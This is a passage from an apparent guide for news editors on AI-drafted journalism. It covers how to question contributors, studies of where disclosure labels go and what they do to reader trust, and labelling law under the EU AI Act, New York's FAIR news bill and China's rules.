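| | It condensed or reworded the piece | Ask for the earlier draft, compare the two, and disclose if most sentences are new |
| Where did the facts and quotations come from? | The contributor can supply the sources | Check them as usual |
| | A chatbot, or the contributor isn't sure | Cut whatever the contributor can't trace to a source |

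The question about who suggested the piece comes first because a hidden sponsor does more harm than a hidden writer. If asked, Miller would have had to name Monsanto or lie. Busy people may not know the answer to the question about drafting. A minister can truthfully say that her press office wrote the article without knowing that it used a chatbot, so the editor should also ask whoever produced the text.

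If a contributor can't explain the argument on the phone, the editor should decline the piece, even if a human wrote it. The editor should usually also decline if the contributor answers questions willingly but won't let the paper tell readers about help with the writing. The exception is a contributor who needs protection, such as a whistleblower whose lawyer helped with the wording. In that case, the editor can describe the help without naming the helper.

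The hardest answer for an editor to handle is a denial they doubt. On 25 November 2026, The New York Times published an essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that attributed more than 70% of it to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* Pangram also classified several of Alpert's other 2026 articles as almost wholly AI, but his work from the 2010s as human. Alpert said he had written all of them himself, he sometimes accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions, and his style had changed over the years.

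The contrast between the contributor's old and new articles is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that he is lying. If the newspaper called him a liar because of a detector result, he would be right to complain. The editor should ask him for notes and earlier drafts, and discuss how the piece developed. If he has nothing to show, she can turn down an unpublished piece without accusing him, but she needs much better evidence once a piece has been published.

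Alpert asked whether writers must now document how they work in case someone challenges them. At a paper that bans AI, they probably should, though keeping drafts is a small burden and most word processors do it automatically. Many contributors won't need to prove anything. Druckenmiller, for example, told the truth as soon as a reporter asked him, the day after publication, and he would probably have told an editor too.

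## Wording and placing the disclosure

An editor who discloses AI use has to choose words readers will understand and put them where readers will see them. Researchers have tested several options on readers, and the results suggest that readers don't reward the honesty.

### Five places for a disclosure

The disclosure can go in the byline, a label above the text, a note at the foot of the story, a "how we made this" box, or a site-wide policy page. Some of these have room for only a word or two, and others reach few readers.

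| Place | Provenance | Accountability | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | That AI wrote some or all of the words, but not what material it worked from | Nothing if it names only software; the responsible person if it names her | Few readers |
| Label above the text | One fact, such as "AI-drafted" | Usually nothing | Few readers |
| Note at the foot | Who did the reporting, what AI did and what a person checked | Who checked the story and where to complain | Readers who stop early |
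| "How we made this" box | The same in more detail, with sources | The same, with the editor's reasons | Readers who have to click to open it |
| Policy page | What the newsroom allows, but not what happened to this story | The newsroom's standards and complaints procedure | Probably most readers of any one story |

Like dpa's general notice, a policy page doesn't show how a particular story was produced. The page is still worth having, because a short disclosure can link to it and readers can hold the newsroom to its promises. A byline, by contrast, is visible to readers but has no room for an explanation.

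Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* measured how many people notice an identically worded disclosure in different positions. Trusting News, an American organisation that advises newsrooms on earning trust, worked with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. They showed real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info to 2,008 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than 80% noticed a disclosure in the sidebar or at the foot of the story. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over a label, and on a translated story only 26% did.

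The figure for disclosures at the foot of the story is probably higher than it would be in ordinary reading, because people who are paid to read an article are more likely to reach the end. Readers can also miss or skip a disclosure at the top. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put the disclosure above the article and told 40 participants to read it first, but six later said they had missed or skipped it at least once.

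Many people now see news away from the publisher's page. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford reported in its Digital News Report 2026 that news organisations' own sites and apps had lost 12 percentage points of reach since 2021. A disclosure in a sidebar doesn't carry over when a story appears in another app. A disclosure in the opening lines of the text is more likely to, though it will still be lost if someone shares only the headline.

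### What a label does to trust

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon tested AI labels on 1,483 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant read one of three stories generated by a start-up's software, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. The byline named an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants also saw a label saying the outlet had used AI to generate the article. Some saw a list of the news reports the software had drawn on.

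On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the outlet averaged 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which means that if someone picked one reader at random from each group, the one who hadn't seen the label would be more trusting about 55% of the time. The real drop in trust may be slightly larger, since some people who saw no label still mentioned AI in their comments, perhaps because of the outlet's name.

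Readers rated the article as equally accurate and fair with or without the label, but those who saw the label thought less of the publisher for using AI. The drop was largest among people who generally trusted the news and those who knew most about how newsrooms work. The label did not change the least trusting readers' opinion of the publisher. A label therefore seems to hurt a newspaper's reputation most among people who are likely to include its best customers.

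The list of sources removed most of the penalty. An editor can do the same with little effort by linking to the documents behind a story and saying who the reporter interviewed, which is good practice anyway.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "False", according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*.

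The label lowered perceived accuracy for headlines but not for Toff and Simon's articles. One likely reason is that an article gives readers names, quotations and details to judge, while a headline gives them little besides the label. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a persuasion experiment with a similar result. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, which moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. Readers can evidently think less of a publisher for using AI and still accept what it tells them.

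Altay and Gilardi also found that readers assume no human was involved in "AI-generated" content unless the label is explained. They gave some participants a weak definition, in which AI had only improved the clarity and style, and others a strong one, in which it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label made people sceptical only if they had the strong definition or none at all.

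This finding helps editors judge whether a loss of trust is bad. If a reader trusted a story less because she learned, correctly, that software wrote it, the disclosure worked, since her earlier trust depended on a mistake. But if she trusted it less because she wrongly concluded that no reporter had attended the meeting it covered, the wording misled her, and better wording could prevent that. An editor should try to prevent only the second kind of loss.

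The penalty also appears outside news. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, summarise 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments trust fell by 16% among students who learned that their professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers who disclosed it. People who used AI often reacted in the same way.

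Schilke and Reimann think AI makes work seem less legitimate because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. In the experiment in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, disclosure lowered trust by making the work seem less typical of how people do such jobs, its author less committed, and the result less authentic. Those judgements concern the worker more than the product, which fits Toff and Simon's finding that readers blamed the outlet and not the article.

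Describing AI as only an assistant doesn't remove the penalty for disclosing it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a text, varying what they said about its author, and found a penalty whether they described it as written wholly by AI or with AI assistance. An editor who labels an AI-drafted story "AI-assisted" would mislead readers and probably still lose some of their trust.

### Does a longer explanation help?

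The experiments conflict most on how much detail to give. Before the test of positions, Trusting News and Toff varied the wording in a larger experiment with 3,995 Americans. The shortest label stated only that AI was used. Longer versions added how the newsroom had used it, then that a human had reviewed the result, and finally why the newsroom had chosen AI. Other participants saw no label, or one saying that no AI was used.

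Disclosing AI use lowered confidence in the outlet, but less so when the label gave more information. The added information helped mostly among people who already trusted the news. Confidence was highest among people who saw no label or the "no AI" label. People were most likely to notice the longest labels, so those labels didn't do better simply because readers overlooked them.

The "no AI" label did better than accurate labels, but it was false. To avoid using real outlets' work, the researchers had drafted all four stories with generative AI and then edited them.

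The experiment also varied the AI use described in the label. Trust in the outlet fell by a small but statistically significant amount when the label mentioned transcribing interviews or analysing documents. It also fell when the label mentioned drafting, but that drop could have been due to chance, so these results don't establish that readers object more to AI transcription than to AI drafting. In the later experiment, which named the real outlets and linked to their AI policies, mentioning summaries produced a drop that could also have been due to chance, and mentioning translation made virtually no difference.

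Prajod and colleagues got a less encouraging result for detailed disclosures. They ran a laboratory study with students, researchers and other staff from a campus, and analysed answers from 34 participants. Everyone read four AI-edited or largely AI-generated stories with no disclosure, then eight more with either a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed disclosure described what AI had done, said that a journalist had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated their trust, chose whether to spend a token to see a story's source, and said whether they would subscribe.

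| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Tokens spent on sources, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure clearly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. The fall in subscriptions looks more worrying for publishers, but it narrowly missed statistical significance overall. The fall was significant for largely AI-generated stories, where only 22% would have subscribed. Judging by the percentages, 18 people saw the detailed disclosures, so 22% is four people.

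The study's design also makes the result hard to interpret. Everyone read the undisclosed stories first, so tiredness or familiarity could account for some of the change. The detailed disclosures also described more AI use than the short ones. For lightly edited stories, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed version listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have been reacting to the additional AI use rather than the additional detail. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study with the same design, reports that the AI-edited articles were easier to read than the partly generated ones, which complicates comparisons between light and heavy AI use.

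Trusting News and Toff's result deserves more weight because it came from over a hundred times as many people and the labels differed by one piece of information at a time. An editor who has decided to disclose AI use should therefore explain it, but she shouldn't expect the explanation to fully restore the trust lost by disclosing.

This also largely resolves an apparent conflict over human review. Ober reports that trust still fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when the disclosure said a person had reviewed the AI's output. In the Trusting News experiment, labels that mentioned review did better. But Schilke and Reimann compared such a statement with no disclosure, while Trusting News found it better than a label saying only that AI was used. Mentioning human review can easily be better than a label that doesn't mention it and still be worse than no disclosure.

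Prajod and colleagues treated checking a source as a sign of distrust, but their source-checking figures can be read more hopefully. In interviews, more participants said they had spent tokens to check sources out of interest in the topic (22) than mentioned trust (19). If a disclosure prompts some readers to look at where a story came from, that is good for readers and for publishers with nothing to hide.

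### What readers say they want

In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% of people said they wanted journalists to disclose AI use. Nearly as many said it would be important to know that a human had reviewed the work, and 87% wanted to know why the journalists had used AI. In Toff and Simon's study, between 81% and 84% of participants thought outlets should alert readers to AI use. Of those, 78% wanted a note explaining how the outlet had used AI, and half favoured a byline crediting the AI. Some participants suggested a universal symbol or a label like the nutrition panel on food.

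According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), which reviews earlier work on labels, readers want to know about AI involvement whether or not they think it affects accuracy. That is a problem for newsrooms that disclose AI only when it has a significant effect on a story.

Readers' comfort also depends on how much of the work AI does. The University of Technology Sydney article *Putting the AI cart before the news horse* (2025) cites the Digital News Report 2025, which found that only 18% of people worldwide were comfortable with news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight. In Australia, that figure had risen from 17% to 21% in a year, while 45% were comfortable with news that journalists produced with some help from AI. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), based on a survey in six countries, found that people preferred AI to do background jobs such as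 editing and translation. They expected that giving AI a larger role would make news cheaper and faster but less trustworthy.

MediaPost reported that only 33% of respondents in the same survey believed journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. Among those who strongly trusted the news, 57% believed this.

Newsrooms in some countries fall well short of these wishes. iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism project, reports that the Digital News Report 2026 found that disclosing AI involvement "remains the exception" in Greek journalism, even though the Athens newspaper journalists' union adopted an AI code in 2025.

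Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland tested the kind of AI disclosure readers ask for by adding it to real stories, with a link to survey questions from Trusting News. After reading the disclosure, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story, 30% said they were more likely to and 28% said neither, according to WVXU (2026), a Cincinnati radio station. The disclosures were a couple of sentences long and usually mentioned human review. The survey probably exaggerates the hostility of ordinary readers, because respondents chose to take part and 30% of them thought news organisations should never use AI.

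Those respondents were more positive than negative about the information in the disclosures, by 47% to 32%. Readers can value a disclosure and still trust the story less because of it, just as someone with a nut allergy is glad that a biscuit packet lists hazelnuts and then doesn't buy the biscuits. Many readers who ask for AI disclosure presumably want to use it in much the same way. The 94% figure is a good reason to disclose AI use, but it doesn't show that readers will think better of a publisher for doing so.

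### When silence pays

If an honest outlet loses trust by disclosing AI use and its competitors lose nothing by staying quiet, every outlet has a reason not to disclose. Labelling may even help the outlets that don't disclose, because the more often readers see AI labels, the more likely they are to assume that an unlabelled story is entirely human work.

The usual reply is that getting caught is worse, and Schilke and Reimann's paper, *The transparency dilemma*, supports this. They found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use, for example after running an AI detector.

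That isn't enough to make disclosure the better choice for a publisher who cares only about trust. Suppose the publisher loses an amount of trust *D* by disclosing, or a larger amount *E* if it stays silent and is exposed, and the probability of exposure is *p*. The expected loss from silence is *p* × *E*, which is smaller than the loss from disclosure whenever *p* is less than *D*/*E*. If exposure loses three times as much trust as disclosure, the publisher does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a single routine story about a council meeting, the chance is probably far below that.

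The chance of exposure grows with every undisclosed story. If each has a 2% chance of being exposed, independent of the others, a publisher with fifty of them has a 64% chance of at least one being exposed. Readers may then doubt the other forty-nine. The harm from disclosure may also add up over fifty labels, or it may shrink as readers get used to them. Toff and Simon gave each reader one story, and Prajod and colleagues gave each reader twelve short ones in a single sitting, so neither study can show which happens.

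The evidence about exposure is also thinner than the evidence about disclosure. Several experiments have tested disclosure on news readers, but Schilke and Reimann studied people such as professors, designers and job applicants. Newsroom scandals don't fill the gap, because they usually involve some other offence. At Sports Illustrated, for example, readers could object to the invented reviewers whether or not AI was involved. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* suggests only that hiding AI use "could" do more damage.

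Schilke and Reimann suggest making disclosure compulsory and enforcing it with tools such as AI detectors. A newsroom would do better to rely on drafts and notes, since detectors classified Margaux Blanchard's copy as human-written. Schilke and Reimann also suggest making AI use an accepted part of the job, which might reduce the penalty for admitting it and so the temptation to hide it from colleagues. It might do little to change readers' minds, though.

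The stronger argument for disclosure is that readers who see a reporter's name believe she wrote the story, and a publisher who knows they are mistaken shouldn't take advantage of it. This holds regardless of who gains from disclosure. Newspapers print corrections on the same principle, even though admitting an error is embarrassing and most errors would otherwise never come to light.

### Three disclosures for one story

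Once the reporter and her editor have revised and checked the model's draft of the bus-route story, the newspaper could truthfully describe the process in several ways.

**Vague:** "AI tools were used in the production of this article."

**Fuller:** "AI helped to write this article. A journalist reviewed it before publication."

A specific disclosure might read, "Ruth Keller attended Tuesday's council meeting and interviewed two bus riders. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of this article from her notes. It also found the passages about buses in the council's 300-page budget, which Keller then read. She revised the draft and checked every quotation against her recording. Tom Brandt edited the article. Send corrections to the city desk."

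| What a reader might ask | Vague | Fuller | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI write the sentences? | Can't tell | Some of them | Yes, in the first draft |
| Who gathered the facts? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Keller, at the meeting, from two riders and from the budget |
| What did a person check? | Can't tell | Something, to some extent | The quotations and the passages about buses |
| Who answers for the article? | Only the publisher | An unnamed journalist | Keller, Brandt and the city desk |
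| What remains unclear? | Almost everything | How closely the journalist looked | How much of the draft survived |

A vague disclosure would apply equally to an article whose reporter had only used a spell-checker and one that nobody had read before publication. Readers who dislike AI will assume the worst, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, and others will ignore the disclosure. It also leaves out who used the tools, so it doesn't help readers tell who is accountable.

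The fuller version at least mentions both AI and a journalist. But "helped to write" understates the model's part, much as the Cleveland.com note did, and "reviewed" could mean an hour's checking or a glance at the headline. Since most people doubt that journalists regularly check AI's work, the word "reviewed" alone is unlikely to convince them.

Someone could check the claims in the specific version. A councillor would know whether Keller was in the room, and Brandt could ask to hear the recording. Readers also learn that a person did the reporting, which many would doubt if they saw only "AI-generated". Naming ChatGPT adds the least, because few readers could conclude anything from the brand, so an editor short of space can cut that first.

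Trusting News offers newsrooms a template with blanks for the tool, what it did, what the journalists checked and what using it allowed them to do. The last blank needs some care. It can give a specific fact, such as "This gave Keller time to interview the riders", if that's true. But one of Prajod and colleagues' detailed disclosures included a sentence about the outlet's "commitment to transparency and responsible innovation in journalism", which would fit any article.

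A disclosure can also be too thorough. In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, a Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli lists her uses of AI, including asking ChatGPT for synonyms and letting autocomplete remind her how to spell "chagrin". She also describes how Google's AI confirmed a false memory of hers but then couldn't find a source for it, so she cut the claim. This works well in a column about transparency. Under a bus story, a list like that would bury the one fact most readers would want, that a model wrote the draft. A note in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) is a better example for everyday use. It says that Claude made a figure from the author's descriptions, over several rounds of feedback, and that the author reviewed and revised everything AI generated.

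The specific disclosure is about sixty words long, which is too long to put above a short article on a phone. Of Prajod and colleagues' 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed wording, but some thought people would skip it as they skip cookie notices. Eight of the 11 who preferred one line suggested a short statement that readers could open for more. This is sensible if the visible part contains the main fact, because so many people miss text they have to open. The newspaper could keep Keller's byline, print "AI-drafted from Ruth Keller's reporting" directly beneath it, and put the rest at the foot of the article.

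The specific version is also useful before publication. If Keller can't truthfully write that she checked every quotation, Brandt should send the article back to her instead of looking for vaguer wording.

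## Checking what the law requires, with and without an editor

In the European Union, Tom Brandt could publish the bus-route story without disclosing the use of AI. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires publishers to label AI-generated text about matters of public interest. It exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, as long as someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Keller and Brandt checked the draft and their newspaper is responsible for it, so they would be free to choose whether to disclose.

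### When Article 50(4) applies

Only two sentences of the Act deal with published text. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will presumably start from them. An editor can apply the test in five steps.

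1. **Who used the AI?** The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that used the system under its own authority. When a reporter drafts with a model at work, her newspaper is the deployer. Personal, non-professional use doesn't count.
2. **Did AI generate or manipulate the text?**
3. **Is the text published?** It is if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay.
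4. **Does it inform the public on a matter of public interest?** It has to communicate facts, knowledge or opinions about something that merits public debate, even if only locally.
5. **Did a person review it or an editor control it, and does someone hold editorial responsibility?** If both halves are true, the publisher needs no label.

The second step covers more than AI drafting, because software can also "manipulate" text that a person wrote. The Act exempts companies that make AI tools from marking the results of standard editing, but the Commission lists no similar exception for publishers. A columnist who uses a tool to reword some of her sentences may therefore fall under the rule, though a competent editor's check would exempt the column.

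The fourth step is broad too. The Commission's examples of what it covers include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. Advertisements and product descriptions fall outside it unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. Drew Ortiz's advice on volleyballs might well have fallen outside the labelling rule, and Article 50(4) does not forbid invented bylines.

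The rule covers op-eds, since opinions count, but it is less clear who has to label them. The Commission doesn't treat an organisation that merely passes on other people's AI content as a deployer. If an investor like Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an op-ed and sent the finished piece to a European paper, he would apparently be the deployer and the paper would not. He could still rely on the paper's editing for the exemption, because the Act doesn't require the reviewer to be the person who used the AI.

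Publishers outside the EU can also be deployers if they foresee readers there and direct or authorise distribution to them. An Ohio newspaper that sells a European edition qualifies, but it is doubtful that one would qualify just because its website can be read in Lyon.

A publisher that does need a label must put it where readers will notice it when they first see the text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, a voluntary guide drafted by independent experts, offers icons for this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that one icon is for fully AI-generated content, one is for AI-modified content, and a third is for publishers who want to attach more information. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". PPC Land's *EU AI content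 rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that publishers who ignore the rules risk a penalty of 3% of turnover.

### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, which must include checking the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that an editor or similar person has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice.

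Correcting the spelling in an AI-drafted article doesn't remove the need to label it, and neither does a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. Having a second AI system review the article isn't enough either, even if a person then tidies the grammar. An editorial policy is also not enough on its own. Wired had a checking procedure when it published Margaux Blanchard's feature, but didn't properly follow it. A publisher that knowingly ran an AI-drafted article that way would have to label it.

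A real check can still miss things. The New York Times published the false Poilievre quotation despite having plenty of editors. A European paper that made a similar mistake wouldn't necessarily lose the exemption, because the guidelines require fact-checking but don't require the checker to be right every time.

Editors may find the rule on timing harder to follow. The exemption lapses if AI substantively changes a story after the editor has approved it. Suppose Brandt approves the bus story at four o'clock, and at five the newspaper's website automatically adds an AI summary above it. The story needs no label, but the summary does unless someone checks it too. Automatic translations also need a label unless someone checks them. Even a newsroom with careful editors could break the law this way, because none of them may think of these software features as writing.

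Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the threshold for editorial control vague. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a media policy researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, told the forum that regular professional editing meets it. That seems right for a newspaper with a copy desk. It is less clear for a site where one editor approves forty AI drafts in a morning, because that work is also regular and, in a sense, professional.

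### The records a publisher needs

The Code's requirements are lightest for established media. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media service providers, as defined in the European Media Freedom Act, can claim the exemption by applying their existing review procedures and professional standards, without creating a separate process for AI. This route is meant for outlets already subject to media law or to self-regulation, such as a press council.

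Other publishers that sign the Code must have a policy for reviewing text before publication. It must identify the person or company with editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures that make the review adequate. Freshfields notes that publishers need not record each review. According to the European Commission, about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. A publisher that doesn't sign can still claim the exemption, but must show the regulator that its own measures are adequate.

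Every publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to reach them. The European Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place for this information, but not for an AI label, because people often don't read them. If a publisher omits the label because someone holds editorial responsibility, that person's name should be at least as easy to find as the label would have been. A byline with a working email address would be enough.

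The lack of records for individual articles suits newsrooms, which have good reason to keep regulators away from their notes and sources. It also makes a false claim of review hard to disprove, because an inspector can establish that a publisher has a policy and employs editors, but not whether an editor read a particular article. Editors would still be wise to keep a line or two on each AI draft, recording who checked it, what they checked it against, and what they changed. This takes less than a minute, and they will want the record if a reader complains.

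### Accountability in place of provenance

Under Article 50(4), a publisher does not have to tell readers that AI wrote a text if it has checked the text and takes responsibility for it.

The exemption for reviewed text has considerable merit. If a story about a council vote is wrong, residents need someone to correct it, which a label doesn't do. The exemption also avoids most disputes over how much of a story AI wrote, which no regulator could settle without demanding drafts from newsrooms. And it gives publishers a reason to check their stories. Experiments on disclosure have found that readers tend to trust labelled stories less, so a publisher that wants to avoid the label has to pay someone to review the text. If the law required a label on every AI-drafted story, a careful newsroom would have to print the same label as a careless one and would gain nothing from its extra work.

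The objection is that the exemption doesn't serve the rule's stated purpose. The Commission wants people to know when content comes from AI so that they can make informed decisions. According to a recital in the Code, the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But review affects only trustworthiness. Whether or not Brandt checked the bus story, a model wrote the first draft, and a reader who sees only Keller's name will be just as mistaken about that.

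Lawmakers might reasonably accept that mistake to keep the rule workable, but that doesn't mean an editor should. Article 50(4) sets a minimum, and Cleveland.com's small note about "assistance from AI tools", despite its faults, goes beyond what the EU would require for the stories its staff have checked. An editor who decides against disclosure can say that she has complied with the law, but her compliance isn't evidence that her readers know who wrote the words.

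The exemption also demands rather little accountability. Someone must hold legal responsibility and be reachable, but Article 50(4) doesn't oblige that person to answer a complaint or print a correction. Those duties come from national media law and press councils, where they exist. Readers of a newspaper already under a press council get fairly solid accountability in place of the AI label, while readers of a corporate blog with a contact form may get very little.

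The Act separately requires the companies that make AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Under the Code, that means a hidden watermark in any text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and usually a free tool for detecting it. Freshfields reports that this duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August. The duty applies even if an editor reviews the text. But a reader would have to suspect that AI was used, find the right company's tool and paste in the story, and Keller's revisions might already have destroyed the watermark.

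### Whether editors can keep up

The exemption's value depends on the quality of the review behind it. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, draws on accounts from 20 media managers of how they were changing their workflows because of AI. The institute describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

An editor with eight hours and ten stories can spend 48 minutes on each. If AI drafting raises the number to sixty and nobody hires another editor, she has eight minutes for each, which is enough to read a short article and look up a name or two, but not to listen to an interview recording.

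Suppose that one AI draft in twenty contains a serious error, and that the editor catches 90% of these errors at ten stories a day but only 60% at sixty. About one serious error then gets through every twenty days at the slower pace, and more than one a day at the faster. The number of stories has gone up sixfold and the number of published errors 24-fold. The figures are invented, but published errors grow faster than output whenever the editor catches a smaller share of them as volume rises.

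An editor's attention is likely to fall even if they have time to check each draft. People who check a system that is nearly always right gradually check less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. As the drafts improve, the editor also gets less practice at finding errors. Clumsy sentences are easier to notice than false ones, and language models rarely write clumsy sentences.

Review can still be real. At Cleveland.com, reporters check AI drafts based on their own notes, so they already know what each draft should contain. That is a much better safeguard than review by an editor who is new to both the subject and the text. A newsroom can also limit its output to what its editors can check, although this would reduce the savings that made AI attractive.

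An editor can check whether her review process still works by tracking how often reviewers send back or substantially correct an AI draft. If they changed nothing of substance in the last 300, either the drafts are very good or nobody is reading them. To find out which, she can have a colleague put known errors into some drafts, such as a wrong vote count or an altered quotation, and count how many the reviewers catch. The colleague has to keep a list of the errors and remove any that remain before publication. Newsrooms may find the test slightly insulting, but airports test baggage screeners in much the same way.

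### New York's bill and China's rules

New York's legislature has chosen a different test, under which an editor's review would not remove the duty to disclose. The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous statement at the top of any news content that generative AI had "substantially" composed or created. It would cover newspapers, websites, podcasts and newsletters accessible in the state, including nearly all those published online. A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

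The bill has an odd exemption: content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label. US copyright protects only what a human created, and the US Copyright Office doesn't consider writing a prompt enough. New York's exemption would therefore depend on how much of the expression came from a person, while the EU's depends on whether a person checked the substance.

The two tests can lead to opposite results. An editor who verifies every fact in an AI draft and changes six words needs no label under the EU rule, but probably would in New York. An editor who rewrites the draft creatively but checks nothing would need a label in the EU and could probably avoid one in New York. The bill is also unclear about articles that only partly qualify for copyright, such as an AI draft containing a reporter's own paragraphs. Publishers would surely argue that those paragraphs exempt the whole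 page.

| Article | EU | New York bill | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft; a person checked every fact and changed a few words | No label | Probably a label | Label |
| AI draft; a person rewrote it thoroughly but checked nothing | Label | Probably no label | Probably a label |
| AI article that nobody read before publication | Label | Label | Label |

The bill doesn't appear to be law yet. Both chambers passed it with bipartisan support, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. BillTrack50's *NY S08451* dates its passage to 5 June 2026 and lists no later signature or veto, and a critic was still treating it as a proposal on 1 October. Governor Kathy Hochul may have acted since, so anyone relying on the bill should check its status first.

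Protecting jobs was always one of the bill's aims. Its opening section declares a strong government interest in preserving "human news work", and the Writers Guild of America backed the bill. Earlier versions, listed under the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), also had sections on telling news workers about AI, overseeing AI systems and protecting workplaces. The legislature dropped these sections and kept the label for readers.

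R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) calls the bill unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and expects it to burden the smallest outlets most. The constitutional objection is serious because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a newspaper print something. Hochul has shown that she takes such arguments seriously. On 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). One of her objections was that it would have covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. The news bill mostly concerns factual reporting, but its definition of news media includes "entertainment reports or programming", so it has some of the same weakness.

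China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, already require labels whether or not anyone has reviewed the text. AI services must add a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable point of the text they generate, and embed hidden information identifying the service in the file. Anyone who posts such text on an online platform must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden information and add their own notice, marking content as "suspected" AI if they find traces of AI but no declaration. A user can ask the AI service for text without the visible notice, but the user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

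Chinese readers should therefore learn where a text came from more often than European readers do, at least when everyone complies. The Chinese system does this by making text traceable to the service and sometimes to the user who requested it. Because the Chinese state punishes unwelcome reporting, that traceability is a serious risk to accept for the sake of a label, and it makes the EU's reluctance to require records of individual articles look more sensible.

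### Three publications under the EU test

The EU rule assumes that somebody edits the text, but much of what people now read online is unedited. The table applies the test to the bus story, to a website that automatically turns policy documents into articles, and to a former town planner's paid weekly newsletter on housing. She uses a model to draft each issue from council papers and checks every figure against them.

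| Step | Reviewed newspaper story | Unreviewed automated site | One-person newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI? | The newspaper | Whoever runs the site | The planner, professionally |
| AI-generated or manipulated? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published, on a matter of public interest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review or editorial control? | Yes, by Keller and Brandt | No | Yes, by someone who knows the subject |
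| Editorial responsibility? | The newspaper | Perhaps nobody identifiable | The planner, who should publish her name and contact details |
| Label required? | No | Yes | Probably not |

The automated site clearly needs a label, since the European Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example of text that does. Enforcement is harder, because the people who run such sites often conceal who they are, which leaves regulators with no one to fine. The duty to label doesn't pass to companies that merely host the site, because they aren't deployers. The rule will mainly affect businesses that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect, and these are also the most likely to have had an editor in the first place.

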